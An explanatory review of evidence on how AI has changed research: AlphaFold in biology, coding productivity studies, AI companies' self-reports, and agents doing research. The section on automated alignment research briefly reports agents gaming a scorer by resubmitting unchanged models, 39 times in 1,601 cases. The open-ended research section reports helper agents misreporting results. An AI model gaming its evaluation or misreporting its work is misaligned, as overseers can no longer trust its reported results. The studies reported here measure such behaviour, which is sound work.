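- **Complementarity.** AlphaFold2 typically predicts a protein's default shape, but proteins move, and they change shape when they bind to a drug or another protein. An experimenter can capture the shape that matters for a particular question.

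Mohnen and Gans provide the best evidence for complementarity. They compared proteins by how much of the structure AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. For a fully covered protein, they estimate that the release raised experimental deposits by 41%, and follow-up deposits on proteins that already had a structure by 64%. The growth was mainly in structures that show a new shape or a protein bound to another molecule, which a default prediction leaves out. Habit alone would not explain why experimenters changed what they measured. The 41% is relative to proteins that AlphaFold covers poorly, so it can include effort that moved from those proteins to better-covered ones, which makes it compatible with Hill and Stein's flat total.

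### More research on neglected proteins

Most biologists who use protein structures don't determine them themselves. For years the biochemist Andrea Pauli had been trying to understand how a protein on zebrafish eggs recognises sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for Tmem81, a sperm protein whose role in reproduction was unknown, led her team to suspect that it forms a complex with two others and that the egg protein recognises this complex. The team confirmed this in the laboratory and published the result in *Cell* in 2024.

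To see whether such cases added up, Hill and Stein used a database in which trained curators link papers to the proteins they concern, leaving out papers that report structures. They estimated a difference-in-differences model of the form

expected papers = exp(α + λ·Unsolved + τ_t + κ_t·Unsolved)

where Unsolved equals 1 for proteins that had no experimental structure before the release, τ_t captures changes in year t that affect all proteins, and κ_t measures how far the unsolved ones depart from them. The model compares percentage changes because the starting levels were so different. From 2017 to 2020, solved proteins had an average of 4.83 papers each and unsolved proteins 0.55.

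After the release, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on solved ones, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers that cover several proteins. These percentages come from an average κ of 0.150 to 0.224 (e^0.150 is 1.16 and e^0.224 is 1.25). By 2024 the relative rise was 35% to 40%. The increase appeared in five of the six largest categories of paper, including work on what proteins do and how they relate to disease.

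The amount of research involved is fairly modest. Unsolved proteins made up 92% of the sample but received about 44% of the papers before the release, counting each paper as split equally among the proteins it covers. If papers on unsolved proteins rose by 22% relative to papers on solved ones, which is the middle estimate, their share would reach about 49%.

The shift towards unsolved proteins is only relative. The number of papers in the database fell for both groups after 2021, by about 39% for solved proteins and 26% for unsolved ones on the middle estimate, probably because curators take a long time to add recent papers. This delay could bias the result. Curators leave out papers they consider redundant, so they might add a paper on an obscure protein sooner than another paper on a famous one. The database would then show a shift towards unsolved proteins in recent years even if research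 had not changed.

Another problem is that only about 2% of protein papers cited any of the main AlphaFold papers by 2024. Papers on unsolved proteins cited them about 50% more often than papers on solved ones, which fits Hill and Stein's account, but so few papers cannot by themselves produce a relative rise of 35%. Either most biologists who use AlphaFold don't cite it, which is plausible for a free database that people look up routinely, or something else contributed. In a draft from March 2026, Hill and Stein also found that research was already drifting slightly towards unsolved proteins before 2021. The rise remained after they adjusted for this drift, which does not appear in their April version, where the sample and definitions are somewhat different.

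A separate analysis supports the main finding. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, used software to identify the genes mentioned in 2.89 million papers, so delays in manual curation could not have affected their results. Among papers that rely on structural knowledge, the share of attention going to genes without a solved structure had been falling for years. It rose after 2021, and by 2025 it was about five percentage points higher than expected from papers that don't use structures. The two teams used different data and comparison groups but found a shift in the same direction, so AlphaFold probably widened the range of proteins that biologists study. The exact size of the effect is uncertain.

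Researchers disagree about whether experimenters also turned to proteins unlike those already solved. Sun and colleagues classed a structure as novel if nobody had previously deposited one for a similar protein. They found that the share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, and that the decline stopped after AlphaFold's release. Mohnen and Gans found that where AlphaFold's predictions were good, biologists did not produce more first structures of unsolved proteins, and the ones they produced were closer to proteins already solved. They also found that structures from new protein families became less common.

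Neither method is conclusive. Sun and colleagues have to assume that the earlier decline would have continued in a straight line. Mohnen and Gans have a comparison group, but their method would miss a change that affected well-predicted and badly predicted proteins equally. Even on the more optimistic account, the novel share only stopped falling. Whether biologists study new proteins will affect future AI systems, because developers train them on data from biologists' experiments. If biologists keep returning to familiar proteins, later models will learn a lot about how those proteins move and little about others.

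### Why drug research has not followed

Much of the excitement about AlphaFold concerned medicine. Developing a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years, so it is too early to judge AlphaFold's effect by counting approved drugs. Hill and Stein looked at a much earlier stage, in which researchers test whether small molecules bind to a protein that might be involved in a disease. Knowing the protein's structure should help because chemists can see which molecules could fit it.

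The analysis found no significant shift in drug research towards previously unsolved proteins, but it doesn't rule one out. The best estimate is a relative rise of 2%, and the published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%. Drug research could therefore have shifted as much as basic research without the analysis detecting it. The data also come mostly from published papers, while pharmaceutical companies do much of this testing privately and never publish it.

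If the true effect is close to zero, one explanation is that biologists had already worked out the structures of the proteins that matter most for disease during the previous five decades. Hill and Stein doubt this. They cite an American government programme's estimate that drugs could target as many as 4,500 human proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15%. Companies seem to stay with familiar proteins largely out of habit.

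They find delay a more convincing explanation. Before a company tests thousands of molecules against a protein, it needs good reason to think that the protein contributes to a disease. That evidence comes from experiments in cells and animals, such as disabling the protein's gene to see what goes wrong. Biologists had shown that HIV-1 could not replicate without its protease before anyone solved the enzyme's structure. AlphaFold reversed this order for thousands of proteins, which now have a structure but no known role. Papers linking previously unsolved proteins to disease increased from about 2023, so drug research may follow once this work matures.

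Hill himself expects the effect to be limited. In an interview for Rob Mitchum's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), he argued that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that fully automating any single task would not meaningfully change its pace. His prediction concerns the whole pipeline, but the data so far cover only its first few years and earliest stages.

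### Which scientists gained

Studies that track scientists give a more favourable picture of AlphaFold than studies that track proteins. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) analysed about 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures in *AI in Science*, a study for the Innovation Growth Lab, which researches innovation policy. Google DeepMind funded their work, but they kept control of the methods, and the lab presents the study as an independent analysis. They counted researchers as building on AlphaFold2 if their work cited it directly or through a chain of citations. They compared these researchers with those doing ordinary structural biology and with those building on other recent advances, some of which also used AI.

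Researchers building on AlphaFold2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than the baseline, a larger difference than for the other advances. Their structures also tended to be less like existing ones, though the 45% to 49% covers all submissions, not just novel ones. The images were less sharp on average. Sun and colleagues found a similar gap in quality, but it disappeared when they compared structures based on equally sharp X-ray data. AlphaFold users are therefore probably taking on harder proteins.

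A 47% rise among AlphaFold users could be consistent with Hill and Stein's flat total. Sun and colleagues linked 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 to papers citing AlphaFold2. If the researchers behind those structures had produced 47% more than they otherwise would have, the total would be only about 7% higher, which is hard to see in a count that varies from quarter to quarter. The 47% is also probably too high an estimate of AlphaFold's effect. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records, but a biologist with an ambitious new project is more likely both to use AlphaFold and to submit more structures.

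The evidence on applied research is mixed. Papers linked to AlphaFold2 were twice as likely as baseline papers to be cited in clinical articles, a much larger increase than for other AI methods of protein prediction. Individual researchers linked to AlphaFold2 saw no such increase. Patents cited AlphaFold-linked papers and researchers 23% to 34% more often, but the increase was about as large for other recent advances. A patent citation shows only that an inventor found a paper relevant, and it can come long before anyone has a working product.

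Publication rates hardly changed. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson put the increase at 2.5% for researchers and 5.1% for laboratories. Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, compared structural biologists with other life scientists and found no change in how many papers the structural biologists published. However, their new projects received 10% more citations, and they published 4% more in high-impact journals. AlphaFold changes what biologists can find out. Chatbots mostly help them write up their findings faster, and AI-assisted writing shows almost the reverse pattern, in which the number of papers rose but signs of better quality were harder to find.

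Yu also found that AlphaFold widened the gap between highly cited scientists and the rest. Highly cited scientists were twice as likely to use it successfully in their research, even though it is free. This is probably because predictions need following up, and established laboratories have the equipment, staff and expertise to do that. Protein structure papers also had more experienced lead authors on average, which could mean that it is getting harder for young scientists to lead this kind of work. By contrast, AI help with writing seems to benefit scientists with the least support most.

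### The withdrawn materials paper

For a few months, the most striking evidence on AI and scientific discovery seemed to come from materials science. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. According to its abstract, reproduced on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2024), an AI tool in a company's laboratory had automated 57% of the work of generating ideas. The top scientists' output had nearly doubled, the bottom third had gained little, and 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work.

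In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It gave few details, citing student privacy. The paper's figures should not count as evidence for or against anything, including the idea that AI helps the best scientists most, which Yu's study supports independently. The paper persuaded people partly because its results were detailed and matched what many economists expected. Its data reportedly came from an unnamed company, so readers could not check them. The AlphaFold studies reach different conclusions on important points, but they draw largely on public archives, and other researchers can repeat the analysis.

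## How much AI speeds up programmers and AI researchers

AlphaFold made one step of biology research almost effortless, but experiments still limit how fast the research moves. The effect of speeding up one step is easier to trace in programming, because programmers keep dated records of nearly every stage of their work, from single lines of code to finished products. AI is also better at programming than at most other work, and AI research consists largely of programming.

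### Timing single tasks

The best-known trial of AI coding tools found that the tools slowed programmers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers to work on 246 tasks from mature projects they had known for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of the time.

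The programmers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The study had so few participants that the size of the slowdown was uncertain (the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%), and the AI tools it tested are long out of date. The finding about self-assessment is less dated. Experts judging work they had just done were wrong about AI's effect by about 39 percentage points.

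METR, where Becker and colleagues work, began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that this time AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put them off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

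This kind of selection can hide a large gain. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts two of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the other eight, so it saves 18 hours out of 100. If the programmer submits only those eight, the trial will show no saving. The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

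Timing tasks had also become harder, because a programmer who gives a task to an agent often works on something else while the agent runs, and then has to guess how long the first task took. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and gets about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour large gains.

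METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or fixed tasks that participants can't choose. These experiments will probably get harder to run anyway, because fewer people will agree to work without AI as it becomes more useful. The best evidence on recent tools comes from records of ordinary work.

### A company that told its programmers to double their output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its programmers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year. The company would judge progress by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check, and merging adds those changes to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records for 802 developers and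 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025.

Some of that rise may have had other causes, so He and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare developers whose AI use changed with coworkers whose use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.46 by April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use.

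The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The average gain over all the months after adoption was 22% on the preferred method. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave 14% and 18%, and neither figure was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these two methods understate the effect because they attribute much of the steep rise in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. They also accept that causation may run partly the other way, since someone who is getting a lot done will use more AI.

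The developers seem not to have gamed this target by splitting one change into two, which would be the simplest way to do it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests in general. He and colleagues could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs, which would be a clear benefit, or new ones that AI had introduced.

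The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022, but 12% and not statistically significant in older ones. This is consistent with METR's first trial, in which AI slowed down programmers working on mature code they knew well.

The cost was modest for a software company. Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. Review was the greater burden. Developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many to read. The company responded mainly by having AI review the code. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Much of the remaining human review was approval without comment.

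For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. People wrote comments on about 39 of the 100 and about 65 of the 310, so they were reviewing more code in detail than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99.

Quality did not drop suddenly afterward. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and developers did not undo a larger share of merged changes. Both are weak tests of quality, because a high merge rate means less once checking has become lenient or automatic, and a change can make code harder to maintain for years without anyone undoing it. Something similar has happened in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests in these projects close without explicit review. Contributors with little stake in a project also got AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with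 less scrutiny, than its core members did.

He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry at the time, because the company was keen on AI, put no limit on what developers could spend on it, and had many new projects. Even under these conditions, doubling took ten months.

### From code to software that people use

A merged pull request is still some way from a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gain further, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. They distinguish three generations of tools:

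- Autocomplete suggests the next few lines as a developer types.
- Interactive agents write and edit code while the developer works alongside them.
- Autonomous agents take a whole task and return a finished pull request.

The study matched each developer who adopted a tool to one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. Comparing them with developers from the same year would have been misleading, because many of those developers were probably using AI without leaving any public sign of it.

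Adopting all three generations of tools raised the number of commits (small batches of changes that a developer saves together) by about 180%, but the gain shrank at nearly every later stage.

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
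| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers changed about 17 times as many lines of code but published only 30% more releases, which are numbered versions of a program that are ready for people to use.

Some of the shrinkage comes from how output is measured. Long-winded AI code inflates the first two rows. The 30% rise in releases leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves, so the fairer comparison is with the 145% rise in commits excluding those agents. Counting releases also misses changes in their size, since a project that publishes a new version every month may keep doing so while putting twice as much into each one.

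The 180% is an average of each developer's percentage gain, which gives hobbyists the same weight as professionals. If a hobbyist goes from two commits a week to four and a professional goes from 50 to 60, the average gain is 60%, but their combined output rises by only 23%. Interactive agents did raise commits more for less active developers, by 217% in the least active quarter compared with 62% in the most active quarter.

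People may also adopt a new tool just as they enter a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis with two products that contain no AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose 23% after people adopted the other, which may itself help programmers. Busy periods could therefore explain only a small part of the gain from AI.

#### Why the gain shrinks

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the work arriving from the stage before with human effort. Code needs someone to check it, fit it together with other people's changes, test it and decide that it is ready. If AI multiplies the code but not this effort, the effort becomes the bottleneck. With the values that best fit the data on autocomplete, the model amounts to

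output of a stage = (0.75 × U⁻³ + 0.25 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where U is the work arriving from the stage before and H is human effort, both equal to 1 before AI. The power of −3 comes from an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

If U doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 43%. Even if U becomes infinite, output rises by only 59%, because people can still handle only a limited amount. Part of the gain is lost this way at each of the five steps from lines of code to releases. With these values, a tool that only wrote code could raise releases by at most about 9%, however much code it wrote.

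Autocomplete does little besides help write code, and it raised releases by 10%. The model should match that figure, because Demirer and colleagues fitted it to autocomplete. Interactive agents are a more informative comparison. They raised releases by 20%, which fits the model only if they also reduce the work at later stages, for example by testing code and preparing pull requests. Demirer and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the middle stages, where the agents did much better than the model predicted, though they call the model highly stylised. Future tools could therefore turn more of the gain in coding into releases if they took over more of the checking.

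Programmers' gains from AI may grow because they get more practice or because the models improve. A study by He and colleagues found that developers gained more as they accumulated use, but it could not separate this from the release of new models in the same months. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among people who adopted Claude Code as soon as it came out levelled off for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change, showed no such rise. This suggests that better models account for most of the growth, in which case companies that adopt AI late may catch up quickly.

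#### Whether anyone uses the extra software

The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions also rose steeply, and new Android apps recovered somewhat after years of decline. But Demirer and colleagues found that the total use each month's new products attracted in their first three months was flat or falling in all three stores. They measured use by ratings for iPhone apps and by downloads for Chrome extensions and Android apps.

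Most of the extra products reached almost nobody. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the new apps are worse or people have no more time for apps than before. Their data also cover barely a year of the agents' use and leave out the software that companies write for themselves. An AI company's internal tools have a guaranteed user, so weak consumer demand doesn't limit their value in the same way.

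### What the AI companies report about themselves

The companies that build AI have the newest models, the largest budgets and the most reason to use both. They report the most dramatic figures for how much AI speeds up their own work, but outsiders can rarely check them.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). In January, an Anthropic spokesperson had put the share at 70% to 90% (Fortune, 2026). The 80% figure covers lines that reached the company's production systems and that it can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions by developers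 in the United States. Their estimate comes from a program that recognises AI-written code in public projects, so it is independent of any AI company.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of productivity. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day and now writes 20 while Claude writes 80 produces as much code as before. Output per person is more relevant. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. That caution is justified, because lines of code rose far more than anything else measured in Demirer and colleagues' data.

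Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them.

People can also be right about how fast they work and still overstate what they gain. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. For example, a researcher might spend an hour using AI to build a data display that would once have taken a week. The gain in speed is enormous, but the gain in value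 is small if the display matters so little to the project that nobody would have spent a week on it.

Anthropic's own example has the same weakness. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presents this as work that would not have happened without AI. If so, the fixes were probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

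Even the lower figures in METR's survey may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who know the earlier research on how people misjudge these gains, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

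#### Who leads the research

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of research and development as a whole Claude "leads" under human supervision. It puts the share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. If those models overrate Claude's role, the estimated share will be too high, and a change in how they rate could look like a change in the work. The index also doesn't measure how quickly work gets done, and a task that Claude leads may not finish any sooner.

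OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that when OpenAI's agents succeeded at tasks of four to eight hours, they had needed human intervention in more than half of cases. If that was also true in October, when the agents succeeded at an estimated 35% of such tasks, they completed fewer than one in five without help.

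OpenAI's researchers have come to rely on these agents. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. By October it was $2,400. Willison guesses that the rise from late July began when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Spending shows how much researchers use the agents but not how much the agents help, because money spent on an agent that fails also counts toward the total.

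#### Why research has not doubled in speed

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A company that sells AI has little commercial reason to understate its effect, but a lower figure also makes its models look less dangerous in a report about their risks.

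This is hard to reconcile with a fourfold gain per person unless staff overestimate their own gains, spend much of the saved time on less valuable work, or soon run into a bottleneck. Anthropic reports that human review became such a bottleneck as its engineers began to produce more code, so Claude now checks every proposed change before it is merged. In a test on past code, Anthropic found that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its claude.ai service.

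Even a real fourfold gain would speed up the whole job by less if it applied to only part of it. If a team spends half its time on work that AI makes four times as fast, and the other half on review, meetings and waiting for experiments, the team works only 1.6 times as fast overall.

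## Research carried out by AI agents from start to finish

If agents could take over whole projects, a team would spend less time waiting for people to do their part. A research project involves choosing a question, planning how to answer it, running experiments, checking the results, writing them up and judging their value. Agents do some of these steps well and others badly. Their most impressive results have come from projects where people set the goal and a computer could check the answer.

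### Two open questions given to agents

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on every step of research except choosing the question. The two questions came from separate papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model can handle. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and a separate computing budget. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

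They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents had begun well. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, and their literature reviews impressed the authors. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing servers, and needed help with only one software fault. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

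The agents' problems began when they dropped their most ambitious ideas after weak early tests came out negative. They had run these tests on small datasets that they invented or picked by hand. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

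The agents checked their work honestly. Kirgis and colleagues found no faked results, and the main agents caught five cases of misreporting by their helper agents. The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that the authors later found. These reviews were mostly negative, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, but neither started again with a new approach. The papers were also poorly written. Both exceeded the nine-page limit, and the personas paper had no figures in its main text, compared with 15 in the original.

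Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work, and they had their own preferred ways of answering the questions. Some of the team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, though, since the agents' own reviewer also turned the papers down. Lack of time doesn't seem to explain them either, because both agents left more than half of their AI budget unused. When the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, nearly all the same failures appeared, though newer models may do better.

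Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that it is also unclear how much progress in AI depends on research into open-ended questions and how much comes from raising a well-defined score.

### Research with a score to improve

Agents do much better when they have such a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten common failures of alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. The failures included deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, sent the model to a separate program for scoring, and read the other agents' results before trying again.

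The score for each benchmark b was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks, a measure that penalises uneven results. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. A method that leaves even one benchmark no better than before scores zero.

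The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents never saw and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. Excluding the cost of training the models, each agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, less than the $150 a human researcher received for one hour.

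The comparison is unfair to the humans, and Chen and colleagues say they do not treat it as a direct one. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not see how it performed and then improve it. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. A second attempt might have fixed this. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Even if 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through random noise, the highest would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The hidden benchmark shows that the agents' gains were real, but a fair comparison would also let the researchers test and revise their ideas.

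People had already chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the rules. Within those limits, the agents didn't seem to need further direction, since 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 that didn't. But their methods were conventional. Of the proposals to address one of the failures, giving in to users' beliefs, 98% used the same basic approach from the existing literature. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope that it would score better by chance.

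Many alignment problems have no benchmark. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research on such problems could look convincing while containing systematic errors that both people and agents miss. Developers would then be confident that a new system was safe when it wasn't.

### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics has a stricter test than any benchmark, because a proof is either valid or not. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, organised into 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and about 9% of them yielded something OpenAI considered worth publishing. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Scientific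 American found that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly put at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each published result cost about 11 times that, or $1,100 to $11,000. If the answer is correct, even $11,000 is a low price for solving an open research problem in mathematics.

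About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. This is very strong evidence that the formal argument is valid, but it doesn't show that the Lean statement is the same as the one in the manuscript. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this for the collection. In September, for example, OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but its Lean proof did not match the written paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed the mismatch, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one.

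The other 58% depend on human readers to catch errors. One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 more, according to Retraction Watch's account in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported three withdrawals in late November. The unchanged count is reassuring only if many experts have read the rest closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

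Even a correct proof may be hard to use. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had simplified his own work, but he doubted whether anyone understood the proof, according to a Financial Times article relayed by 72news.ru (2026). Nobody had finished checking it by late November. According to the same page, a mathematician at Anthropic had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, and researchers had verified the proof. Because this claim is so large, it needs better confirmation than this secondhand report.

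The quality of the writing varies widely. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the manuscripts as AI slop, while another mathematician found that those he had looked at cited earlier work better. It is also unclear who chose the questions. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

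### Why a checkable answer helps

A reliable way to check answers makes reinforcement learning more effective. It also helps after training, because an agent can make many attempts and keep the ones that work. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct answer.

But the agent has to know which attempt succeeded. Suppose a check accepts every correct answer and also accepts a wrong one with probability f. If a share p of the attempts is correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

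p / (p + (1 − p)·f)

If 1% of an agent's attempts are correct, and a checker accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones, only 17% of the accepted answers are correct, however many attempts the agent makes. If the checker accepts only 0.01% of the wrong ones, 99% are correct. The proof checker Lean brings this error rate close to zero for the logic of a proof, but a person skimming a persuasive manuscript probably does not.

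Researchers can also try ideas faster when a computer can check the results than when they have to grow cells or build an instrument. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) points to a public table of the largest known networks that satisfy certain limits on their connections. A computer can check any new entry exactly. By 7 October 2026, contributors had replaced records 192 times that year, in 80 of the table's 126 categories. The log is incomplete and doesn't show that AI caused the rise in new records, but the timing is consistent with that explanation.

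The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also checked the agents' work, but the agents couldn't learn from a rejection which experiment would have been better. Both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

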